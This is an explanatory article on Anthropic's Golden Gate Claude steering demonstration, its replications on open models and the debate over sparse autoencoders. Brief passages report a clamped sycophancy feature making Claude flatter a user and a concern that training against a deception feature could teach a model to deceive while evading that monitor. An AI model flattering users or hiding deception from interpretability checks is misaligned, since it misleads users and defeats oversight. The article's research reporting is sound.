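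That makes the desperate replies poor evidence of suffering. The cheerful replies are no better as evidence that nothing was wrong, since the model had also cheerfully denied mentioning the bridge. When Anthropic's team discussed the later injection experiments with the publication Transformer, it warned against drawing conclusions about consciousness from them. Those experiments at least compared a model's reports with a known internal state. Nobody made such a comparison for Golden Gate Claude's apparent distress. It would have required finding features related to distress in Claude 3 Sonnet and checking whether they were more active during the failed attempts than when the model was writing about somebody else's frustration. Even a clear difference would have shown only what the model was representing, not whether it felt anything.

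## Repetitions on open models and comparison with prompting

Outsiders never had a chance to measure Golden Gate Claude's behavior over hundreds of answers. They can do this with open models, whose weights anyone can download, and several researchers have since steered these models toward a chosen concept and scored the results. Most also tried telling the model to mention the concept, which worked better.

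### The Eiffel Tower Llama

The closest repetition dates from November 2025, when Louapre, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, tried to make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. He knew of no earlier public reproduction of Anthropic's demonstration.

He searched ready-made sparse autoencoders for Llama on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features and steer models with them. Anthropic's feature came from the middle of its model, so he looked at layer 15 of Llama's 32 layers. Only one feature there clearly represented the tower. It is active on about 7 in 100,000 tokens, and its strongest examples all mention the tower by name.

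His first trials showed how much the right strength depends on the request. When he added 8 units of the feature's direction and asked "Who are you?", Llama answered as if it were a large metal structure. At 11 units, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. But when he asked for business ideas, Llama clearly mentioned the tower at 11 units, while 8 units had no obvious effect except perhaps a hint of French food and culture.

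The metal structure answer closely matches the laboratory answer in which Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge. The public model, by contrast, gave its name as Claude when riceissa asked who it was. Developers also train Llama to give its own name, but steering overcame that training. Anthropic's public clamp may therefore have been weaker relative to the training it had to overcome, though these are single answers from two very different models.

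To go beyond single answers, Louapre borrowed a scoring method from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues. A language model acts as the judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

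If any of the three scores is zero, $H$ is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, and one with 1, 1 and 2 gets 1.2. An ordinary average would not work here, because a model that never mentions the tower but otherwise answers perfectly would get 0, 2 and 2, for an average of 1.33, which is higher than the average of Louapre's steered model.

He tried a range of strengths on 50 everyday instructions. Below 5, Llama behaved almost normally and didn't mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, mentions of the tower increased while fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. Above 10, the mentions of the tower disappeared too, and the model wrote things like "E E E E E". The best overall score came at 8.5, a little over half the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

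Louapre then ran 400 other instructions at a steering strength of 8.5. For comparison, he gave the unsteered Llama a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response, whatever the topic. The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency. Overall, the prompted model scored 1.67 and the steered model 0.44. Scores varied a lot between answers, but with 400 answers from each model, this difference is much too large to be due to chance.

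The overall score of 0.44 implies that simple steering failed on at least 56 percent of answers, even at the best strength and with a feature chosen for its clarity. An answer that avoids a zero on all three criteria scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44 percent of the steered answers did so. In the rest, the tower was missing, the model ignored the instruction, or the text was broken.

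Across the trials, the concept score was negatively correlated with both instruction-following (−0.28) and fluency (−0.37). Instruction-following and fluency were strongly correlated with each other (0.80), and repeated phrases accounted for much of the damage to both. Users of Golden Gate Claude had described the same tradeoff between obsession and usefulness but couldn't measure it. These figures don't apply to Claude 3 Sonnet, because it stayed fluent in most of the published conversations, whereas Llama's main failure was repetition.

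A high score for prompting also doesn't mean that a prompt produces the same behavior as clamping. Louapre thought the prompted Llama mentioned the tower as if checking a box, without working it naturally into the answer. The judge gave full marks for concept only if the reference was natural, but it had just three grades to choose from. None of his 800 or so instructions asked the model to *stop* mentioning the tower. Such a request might override a system prompt, but it mostly failed to override Anthropic's clamp in riceissa's game.

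### Clamping and other adjustments

Louapre got 0.44 by adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction. He also tried clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done with the bridge, and set it to 8.5. Llama then referred to the tower more often, and the other scores didn't get worse. He published this comparison only as charts, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

It is also unclear why clamping helped. Clamping never pushes harder than adding the same value, and it pushes less where the text already concerns the tower. Louapre suggested that clamping might counteract other features that suppress the tower, but he didn't test this, and a weaker push seems poorly suited to overcoming suppression. He also proposed that clamping prevents excessive activations, which should have improved fluency.

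Louapre improved quality more clearly by making Llama's choice of tokens less random and slightly penalizing tokens that had already appeared. This reduced repetition and improved fluency without making Llama mention the tower less often. Wu and colleagues had rejected a repetition penalty in their own tests as unfair, because it often doesn't resemble normal use. Anthropic's announcement of Golden Gate Claude doesn't mention any such settings, so these settings could account for part of the difference in fluency between the two models.

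Steering several features at once helped less than Louapre had expected. He found 19 features for the tower in seven layers, chose eight from the middle layers, and used an automatic search to find a good strength for each. Fluency and instruction-following improved, the concept score fell slightly, and the overall score was only marginally better than with one feature.

Templeton and colleagues had suggested that a clamped feature needs an unnatural strength because the related features that would normally be active with it are missing. If that were the main reason, adding some of them should have helped a lot in Louapre's experiment. But his eight features all represented the tower itself, and he thought they might duplicate one another. The features that accompany the Golden Gate Bridge in ordinary text are more varied, and nobody has tried adding such a mixture.

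Louapre considered his results with clamping and the new settings to be in line with the success of Anthropic's demonstration. About 20 percent of prompts still led to a score of zero on at least one criterion, apparently in his best version, and prompting remained more effective.

### Steering hundreds of ordinary features

The Eiffel Tower is only one concept, chosen because it resembles the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, tests how well steering works in general. It uses two open models from Google, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the weights and biases set by training), and tests two layers of each. Its concepts come from feature labels in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models.

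Wu and colleagues tried to make a model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. For the autoencoder method, they steered with the feature whose label had supplied the concept. For prompting, they had another language model write an instruction to include the concept, and put it before the request. They also tried several kinds of fine-tuning and other ways of finding a direction to add to the model's activations.

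Prompting had the highest average overall score, 0.894 out of 2, and fine-tuning came second. Adding a feature's direction averaged 0.165. By the same reasoning as before, at least five in six of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one measure. Stronger steering also lowered the scores for following instructions, as it did in Llama.

Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's kind of clamping separately. It scored only 0.088 on average, about half as much as addition. Louapre found that clamping did better than addition in Llama, and suggested that the different model or concept might be responsible. In Wu and colleagues' tests, clamping did better on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than on the smaller one. If clamping improves with model size, that would help explain why it worked so well in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is presumably much larger than either Gemma, but two sizes are too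 few to establish a trend.

These low averages are consistent with what users saw in May 2024. Anthropic selected one feature out of millions after testing what activated it and what clamping it did, whereas *AxBench* measures steering with features that nobody has selected in this way. If only one feature in twenty steered as well as the bridge feature, the average would be poor, but a company could still find a feature that made an excellent demonstration.

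The method of choosing concepts also put the autoencoders at a disadvantage, because they can lose points for a wrong label as well as for weak steering. A feature's label is a guess, usually written by a language model that has seen some of the text on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature labeled "baseball" actually stands for scores and statistics. Steering with it would produce numbers and the judge would find no baseball, while a prompt asking for baseball would still work.

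Wu and colleagues also developed a method that learns one direction per concept from labeled examples, and found it competitive both for steering and for detecting concepts in text. So steering by adding a single direction can work, despite the poor result for autoencoders. How well it works depends partly on how researchers find the direction, and an autoencoder finds its directions without any information about which concepts people will want.

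### Choosing and naming features more carefully

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued that the benchmark had underrated sparse autoencoders, which, according to the rest of the paper's title, "*can* outperform simple baselines". They kept the benchmark's scoring and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but changed how they named features, which features they used and how strongly they steered.

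They named features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and predicted a given tag whenever that share passed a threshold. If the predictions for a tag were good, the tag became the feature's name. A good match required the feature to be active on most posts with the tag (roughly, sensitivity) and on few posts without it (roughly, specificity).

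Their formula penalizes false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, it counts each false alarm about ten times as much as a missed post, so it favors features that are reliable when active over features that catch every mention. Anthropic's evidence about the bridge feature is also much stronger on specificity than on sensitivity.

Jørgensen and Hansen then kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum. They dropped rare tags, and features that scored poorly on an existing measure of how well a feature steers. They said that Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features, so they instead chose a strength for each feature from 20 options and scored it on answers they had not used to choose it. They steered with Anthropic's clamping method.

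On several forums, the steered model scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the two layers of this model in *AxBench*, roughly three and a half times the earlier average of 0.165 for autoencoders. The comparison with that average is loose, because it also includes the smaller model, and Jørgensen and Hansen used other layers and concepts. A random sample of 100 features with their old names still scored about as badly as in the original benchmark, so more lenient judging doesn't explain the gain.

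Prompting still outperformed steering, and the simpler names helped prompting too. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that steering is "not fully competitive with prompting", so their title is misleading about the simplest baseline. They consider that baseline somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions but not to respond to clamping.

Part of the gain came from selection alone, since features that passed the new procedure steered better than random ones even under their old names. This supports the view that Golden Gate Claude worked well because Anthropic had a good feature, and that many others in the same autoencoder might have made a dull demonstration. Removing the measure of steering ability from the procedure made only a modest difference, so features that clearly respond to a concept may often also steer the model toward it.

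Jørgensen and Hansen published some steered answers with the judge's scores. They picked the China, alcohol and poster examples below at random from answers at steering strengths that had a visible effect, but chose the cavalry example to show a failure of the benchmark.

| Request | Steered feature | What the model wrote | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
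| Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | China | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Good evening" in French | Alcohol | "Bonsoir", then advice to drink responsibly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A review of a symphony concert | Poster | A review full of posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make "The chicken is ready to eat" less ambiguous | Cavalry | A sentence about a hungry horse, then one about a cooked chicken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

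Golden Gate Claude's answers would probably have been just as mixed. Its love story about a car and a bridge contains the concept and fulfills the request, so it might have earned close to 2. The pretzel recipe resembles the guide to Beijing, and if a judge gave it zero for instruction-following, its overall score would also be zero. The benchmark doesn't reward what made the model popular, and a version tuned for the highest score would have been less funny.

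The last row shows a weakness of the judge. A hungry horse is at least close to cavalry, but the concept score is zero. Another response also got zero when the model, with a Spain feature clamped, wrote a Spanish comment in some computer code. Louapre's judge sometimes did not count Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, students tended to be more generous than the AI judge on some scores. An AI judge like these would also have missed some of Golden Gate Claude's indirect references, such as fog and marine wind.

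Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders, but Louapre had some success on the same model with a different set. Results therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. The autoencoders in the improved Gemma test had about 131,000 features, while the one containing the Golden Gate Bridge feature had 34 million.

### Labels that don't predict the effect

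Choosing a feature by the text that activates it works only if steering with that feature has the matching effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check this too narrowly, by naming a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, steering with it at one typical strength, and accepting the name if the result fits. They instead steered with each feature at several strengths in both directions, alone and together with other features, and compared the results with those from steering in random directions.

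Their main example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a feature that was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They accordingly named it "AI self-disclaimer". Anyone would expect that adding more of this direction makes disclaimers more common. They asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength:

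| Amount of the direction added | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% |

Steering the feature in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model often wrote like a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The feature's name fits the text that activates it but doesn't predict the effect of amplifying it.

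Much of that philosophical text was poor, though. The test for broken answers checks only for very short replies, the same word six times in a row, or a long run of one character, so a model that keeps repeating whole phrases can pass it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the answers at +500 had less than half the word variety of ordinary ones, and only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The loss of disclaimers may therefore partly reflect damage.

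A similar feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model avoids this problem. Subtracting 200 units of its direction reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent of answers. The model also began to call itself "we", which it did in 5.6 percent of ordinary answers and in all 36 steered ones. The vocabulary of the steered answers was about as varied as usual. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as their clean case. The drop in disclaimers is less surprising than the Qwen result, since removing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, but the shift to "we" is unexpected.

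The bridge feature's label has better support than either of these. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen based their labels on a limited set of their own models' answers, whereas Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature on large text collections, several languages and a photograph. Clamping the feature upward then had the effect expected from its label. But the published answer about the model's physical form comes from a single clamping strength, and the public version probably ran at one fixed strength too. The feature might have a different effect at strengths Anthropic didn't show, or when clamped to a negative value.

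The same study also tested whether a very strong clamp breaks a model only because of its size, by comparing features with random directions of the same length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 17.9 units of a feature's direction in Llama 3.1 8B while the model handled everyday requests, such as a soup recipe. They flagged 12.5 percent of the answers as broken, and the variety of words fell to 27 percent of normal. Random directions of the same length broke none of 120 answers and left 90 percent of the variety. Direction therefore matters as well as size, at least in this range, and the feature's direction may have contributed to the nonsense that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote at extreme strengths.

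Moderate steering left Llama's language intact. Adding 10 units of the same feature, which represents encyclopedic talk about science and AI, brought that vocabulary into 50 to 80 percent of answers about soup, car engines and flat tires, with no loss of variety. This is the nearest open counterpart to a coherent Golden Gate Claude, although the steering introduced a style of talk rather than an object. The company Goodfire had trained the Llama autoencoder on the same chat version of the model that the study steered. The Qwen and Gemma autoencoders had been trained on versions of those models from before their training as assistants.

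Steering three features together could make an answer's content absurd while keeping its format. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three related features in Gemma, the model offered a recipe for "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". More than half of its answers to everyday requests were broken at that setting, compared with none when they amplified one of the features alone by the same amount. Willison's pretzel recipe had the same mix of correct format and absurd ingredients, but came from clamping a single feature. Strongly clamping the bridge feature also strengthens any features with overlapping directions, so the two cases may be more similar than they appear.

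Researchers don't yet know how often a feature's label fails to predict its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case. They don't conclude that such features are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths where a change of style might have appeared. They cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues suggesting that features rarely both respond cleanly to a concept and steer well toward it. The bridge feature did both, so it was a good choice for a public demonstration but not typical of features in general.

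## How researchers and journalists read the episode

The bridge feature worked better than most features do, so reactions to Golden Gate Claude depended on how far people generalized from it. Anthropic presented the model as a sign that the company was beginning to understand language models, described the change as precise, and hoped the same techniques would make models safer. Many people outside the field thought the technique was new, though Anthropic's researchers had not claimed that.

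### Whether it showed growing understanding

About a week after the release, Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors, explained Anthropic's reasoning on The New York Times' technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* (2024). He compared clamping to testing whether a nerve controls the arm by shocking the nerve and seeing whether the arm moves. Clamping was meant to show that the feature wasn't merely correlated with the bridge. Batson concluded that the feature "is where the Golden Gate Bridge sits" in the model.

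That conclusion goes a little further than the analogy supports. If shocking a nerve moves the arm, the nerve must have some route to the muscles, but other nerves may have one too, and the shock doesn't show which of them a person uses to pick up a cup. Clamping likewise didn't show that the model represents the bridge in only one place, and the autoencoder had used several features to represent the single word "Bridge".

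Batson also said that the feature activates when a text describes crossing the water from San Francisco to Marin County, at the bridge's northern end, without naming the bridge. This is a better test than the published passages and the Wikipedia sentences, which all name the bridge. But he didn't give the wording or the strength of the response, and it would help to know whether the feature also responds to descriptions of ferries, which cross the same water.

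Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who co-hosts the podcast, asked why anyone needs to understand these models, since people use Tylenol and some anesthetics without anyone knowing exactly how they work. Batson replied that both can kill people, and that drug companies do a huge amount of research to learn what makes some drugs safe and others dangerous. He thought of interpretability as the biology that would lead to better medicine.

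Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, told Roose that the roughly 10 million features found so far might be a small fraction of the total. There could be hundreds of millions or even billions, and finding them all would cost far more than building the model had. Batson agreed that simply scaling up the method would be prohibitively expensive, because it gives every rare concept its own pattern. He hoped for better methods, and thought researchers might need to examine only the parts of a model that worried them.

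Even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

John Pressman, whose comment Mowshowitz endorsed in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, thought that critics underrated the value of learning which categories a model uses by itself. Researchers who build a steering direction from their own examples impose their own categories on the model, so they learn little about this. A sparse autoencoder gets no list of concepts, so if many of its features still match human ones, we have some reason to think that the model learned similar concepts. This is a good argument for the paper, but Golden Gate Claude adds little to it, because people already knew that a model trained on so much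 text would have learned about the bridge.

### Whether the change was precise

Batson's description of the clamp's strength complicates the phrase "a precise, surgical change". He said the feature was set high enough for the bridge to keep coming up, but not so high that the model would just repeat the word "bridge". Each answer was therefore a mixture of ordinary Claude and extra "bridgeness". This suggests Anthropic chose the strength by looking at the answers, much as a developer revises a prompt until the replies look right.

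Roose described an exchange about the Rwandan genocide in which the model gave some factual bullet points, wrote that the genocide had occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937, and labeled its own statement false. The genocide took place in 1994, and 1937 is the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. Batson explained that Claude constantly reads what it has written so far, and that the rest of the model had detected that something was wrong.

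The clamp changed the place and date the model gave for a historical event that has nothing to do with San Francisco, though it left enough of the model's knowledge intact for it to recognize the error, which could count in favor of precision. Other effects were harmless but also went beyond the feature's label. According to Batson, when someone asked the model for its favorite food, it recommended eating cioppino, a San Francisco fish stew, on the bridge. Casey Newton, the podcast's other host, took such answers to show how concepts cluster in these models. That fits the paper's finding that features for other San Francisco places lie close to the bridge feature.

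Anthropic had seen a similar conflict in the laboratory when its researchers clamped a feature for slurs. Claude alternated between using slurs and saying how horrible it was to use them, which the researchers found unnerving. Mowshowitz had not predicted this behavior but thought it made sense, given how Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. In both cases the clamp added a tendency without removing the ones that opposed it.

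### Whether the technique was new

Researchers had steered language models by adding directions to their activations at least a year earlier. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a method called activation addition, which they tested on OpenAI's older GPT-2-XL model. They ran two contrasting phrases through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model wrote. Using one phrase about constantly discussing weddings and another about not discussing them, they could steer unrelated text toward weddings.

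A model that keeps bringing up weddings closely resembles one that keeps bringing up a bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged the link to earlier work in their list of key results, where they wrote that their steering "extends prior work on steering models using other methods".

The main difference is where the direction comes from. In activation addition, the researcher chooses the concept first, whereas an autoencoder produces directions that people name afterward. Training the autoencoder takes much more computation, but a company needs to do it only once per model. The difference doesn't matter much for making a model constantly bring up a famous bridge, since anyone could write phrases about that.

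Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought enthusiasts and critics were talking past each other. Much of the excitement seemed to him to come from people who had never heard of steering and found a bridge-obsessed model novel. Critics who dismissed the work as "steering with extra steps" were responding to that popular impression, while the researchers had mainly wanted to show that sparse autoencoders work on large models. In his comment, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Nanda said Claude 3 Sonnet was probably the largest model he had seen anyone steer. He praised imaginative features such as the one for bad code, but still considered the work "a difference in degree not kind".

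The researcher known as Davidad had been enthusiastic about steering for more than a year by then, and expected it to become as important as system prompts within a few years. The later tests on open models, in which a simple prompt usually beat steering, make this look unlikely for ordinary uses. Batson seemed to prefer prompting for those. When Roose asked him whether users would get dials for flattery and harshness, he suggested that anyone who wanted harsh criticism from Claude should just ask for it.

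### Whether it mattered for safety

Anthropic hoped developers could manipulate dangerous features as it had manipulated the bridge feature. Batson thought monitoring was one of the easiest applications. If a feature represents scam emails, it should be active whenever the model writes one, however a user got around the model's training, and the developer could then stop the reply.

He was also interested in cases where the reason for an answer matters more than the answer. In one of the paper's experiments, a user claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Claude normally explained that the phrase has a long history, but with a sycophancy feature clamped high, it praised the idea as genius. A model that had never heard the phrase might sincerely give the same praise, so one would have to examine the model's internal state to tell whether it was flattering the user.

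These uses require more from a feature than the demonstration did. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer too much from the existence of features for deception and similar things, because knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different. For example, a deception feature could be active while a model summarizes a detective novel.

Roose asked whether the research was dangerous, since someone could turn harmful features up. Batson said it added no risk because people who have their own copy of a model can already remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and he cited a paper that put the cost at about $2 of computing. He added that Anthropic had released "Golden Gate Claude, not scam email Claude", and would put any wider access to features through its usual safety checks. His comparison applies to people who control a model's weights. A company that sold access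 to feature controls would make them available to everyone else, which is presumably why he mentioned the checks.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the sharpest criticism. On 5 May 2024, before the paper came out, he published ten predictions about what it would contain. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reprints them with his probabilities and his later verdict that he "went 10 for 10", meaning that the predictions he thought likely came true and the others did not.

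| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | Did it, by his count? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the text that activates a feature makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fixing a harmful behavior that the autoencoder's training data covered | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through features that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
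| Using the autoencoder to block abilities its training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs from poor reconstruction | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training (training against deliberate disturbances) on features | 10% | No |
| Fixing a new fault that the training data didn't cover | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had chosen by looking at features | 5% | No |

Casper calls experiments like Golden Gate Claude "streetlight" edits, after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Anthropic found a bridge feature and showed that the feature could make the model talk about bridges. A harder test would start with a list of desired changes, then check whether features can produce them as well as other methods can.

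Casper also gave the paper a score. For each item with probability $p$, it earned $1-p$ if it contained the item and lost $p$ if it didn't. The total is the number of items it contained minus the number that his probabilities had led him to expect:

$$3 - (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

He said this fell short of his expectations, but the shortfall is small. If the ten outcomes were independent and his probabilities were right, the standard deviation of the score would be about 1, so a result of −0.74 would be ordinary. The pattern in the table supports his complaint better than the total does, because the paper contained the three kinds of experiment already common in the field and none of the seven that could have shown an advantage in practice.

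From this, Casper began to suspect that "safety washing" (using safety to improve a company's image) explained Anthropic's recent interpretability work better than practical safety did. Mowshowitz thought this held the company to an unreasonable standard. Casper was asking whether the technique beats the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it works at all on a large model and what it can do. Mowshowitz was confident that the team cared about real progress. One author had assured him that the examples were not cherry-picked, and he noted that Anthropic had also published 3,000 random features.

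He still agreed with part of the criticism. He thought Anthropic was in many places "putting the best possible foot forward". Olah and other researchers were careful in their own comments, but the overall presentation made it easy to conclude too much. Publishing random features answers the charge that only a few features make sense, but not Casper's main point, because even an autoencoder full of sensible features might be less useful than a cheaper tool.

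Before Golden Gate Claude, some outsiders had already greatly overstated what interpretability research had achieved. After Anthropic's 2023 paper on a small model, a viral thread on X claimed that the hard problem of interpretability had been solved and that safe superintelligence was certain to follow. The investment firm a16z told Britain's House of Lords in written testimony that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Mowshowitz called the testimony fraud, and Nanda agreed that a16z was to blame, not hype from Anthropic. Both claims show why critics worried about how people would receive a vivid example.

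Mowshowitz also worried about what would happen if developers began to train models on the results of such tests. Nothing had yet pushed Claude 3 Sonnet to arrange its concepts in a way that would mislead an observer. But if training rewarded a model for keeping a deception feature's activation low, the model could learn to deceive by some other internal route, and the feature would no longer warn of deception.

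### How opinion of sparse autoencoders changed

Mowshowitz expected most of the achievements missing from Casper's list to arrive within a year, but some of the strongest evidence from that year counted against this prediction. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. Batson had described very similar monitoring as an easy application.

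The team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. It needs no dictionary of features and takes little compute to train. The probes did better, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders at first seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them worked about as well. The researchers did not rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

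Defenders could reply that classifying messages is an odd test of a tool for discovery. If developers already know what they are looking for and have labeled examples, a probe fitted to those examples has an obvious advantage. Neither result directly contradicts Pressman's argument. But Anthropic had tied its demonstration to safety, and its own researcher had proposed monitoring for known dangers as one use, so the poor results count against hopes for that use.

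Others remained optimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a later essay that several breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track and had "a real chance of success". He compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI of a model, and warned that AI was advancing faster than interpretability. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thought that sparse autoencoders already kind of worked and could work very well in future, although they hadn't helped in agarriga's own research.

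A more basic doubt is whether autoencoders find the features that a model really uses. Nobody has a list of Claude 3 Sonnet's true features to compare with the autoencoder's. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they chose. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Artificial data may be easier or harder than a real model's activations, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Claude. But the result makes it risky to treat the bridge feature as proof that the other 12 million or so live features are equally real. The evidence for the bridge feature itself comes from separate tests of what activates it and what clamping it does.

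In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the basic reason for using autoencoders. He had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, including a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and Olah misread the circuit. They had assumed that later neurons read the car feature back out of the dog neurons, but he found that no later neuron does.

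He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to faults in its design, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

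Language models also look much cleaner to him than they did in 2023. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, counting the two ends of each neuron's range separately, he estimates about 90 percent have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from neurons that gradually come to detect more. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

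Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay. He says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Aizi's objection about weak activations in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is similar, but Cammarata regards the weak cases as sensible extensions of the strong ones.

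If he is right, the clamping result still stands, because adding the bridge direction changed what the model wrote whether or not its neurons are in superposition. But training a second network with 34 million features would look less necessary, because researchers might have found a neuron in one of the model's layers that responds to the bridge and amplified it instead.

### What the press reported

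Roose's first article in The New York Times covered the paper, not the public demonstration. He presented the research as good news that could help solve the black-box problem and let companies control their models better. Olah told the newspaper that many challenges remained, but the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Mowshowitz found the coverage "reasonably accurate" but worried that it made the progress seem larger than it was.

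The podcast covered both the paper and the demonstration, and it was less careful at the start than Batson was later. Roose opened by saying that Anthropic "had basically mapped the mind" of Claude 3, though he also mentioned Olah's estimate that the known features might be a tiny share of the total. He said about 10 million features matched concepts people can understand, but the researchers had examined only a sample of them. The blurb for the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check*, presents the experiment that made Claude obsessed with the bridge as "a major breakthrough" in understanding. That credit belongs mostly to the paper, since steering a model toward a topic was the older part of the work.

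Newton's remarks show how hard it was to fit the research into the usual story about chatbots. Earlier in the episode, while discussing Google's AI search answers, he said that language models "truly do not know anything" and only reshuffle words from the internet. Yet he listened with evident pleasure as Batson described a conceptual map inside Claude, in which a romantic breakup lies near political tensions. Such a map is at least some evidence that language models do more than reshuffle words.

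The most common inaccuracy was about what the model believed. Roose said that Anthropic had activated Claude "to believe that it is the Golden Gate Bridge", and Batson had just used similar language. Batson then added that the model was also always thinking about the bridge, which better describes most of the public answers. Anthropic was more careful in its announcement, writing that the model would probably say it *imagines* it looks like the bridge. In the conversation that riceissa saved, the model gave its name as Claude.

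Spyscape's *What's In The Box?*, a popular article on reading AI models' minds, got more of the mechanism wrong. It says researchers located "a specific point" inside the model, whereas the bridge feature is a direction across the whole residual stream. It also says this was the first time anyone had found an idea inside an AI, which the 2023 wedding experiment contradicts.

Better-informed writers made smaller slips. Willison, who called the model "absurdly fun and weird", wrote that Anthropic had boosted the "weight" of features. The word is natural in everyday English but misleading here, because a model's weights are the parameters set by training, which Anthropic had not changed. Anthropic told the public that it had found "a specific combination of neurons", although the autoencoder worked on the residual stream, whose values are not strictly neurons. Both phrases give a beginner roughly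 the right idea, but a reader could not work out from either one why Anthropic needed an autoencoder.

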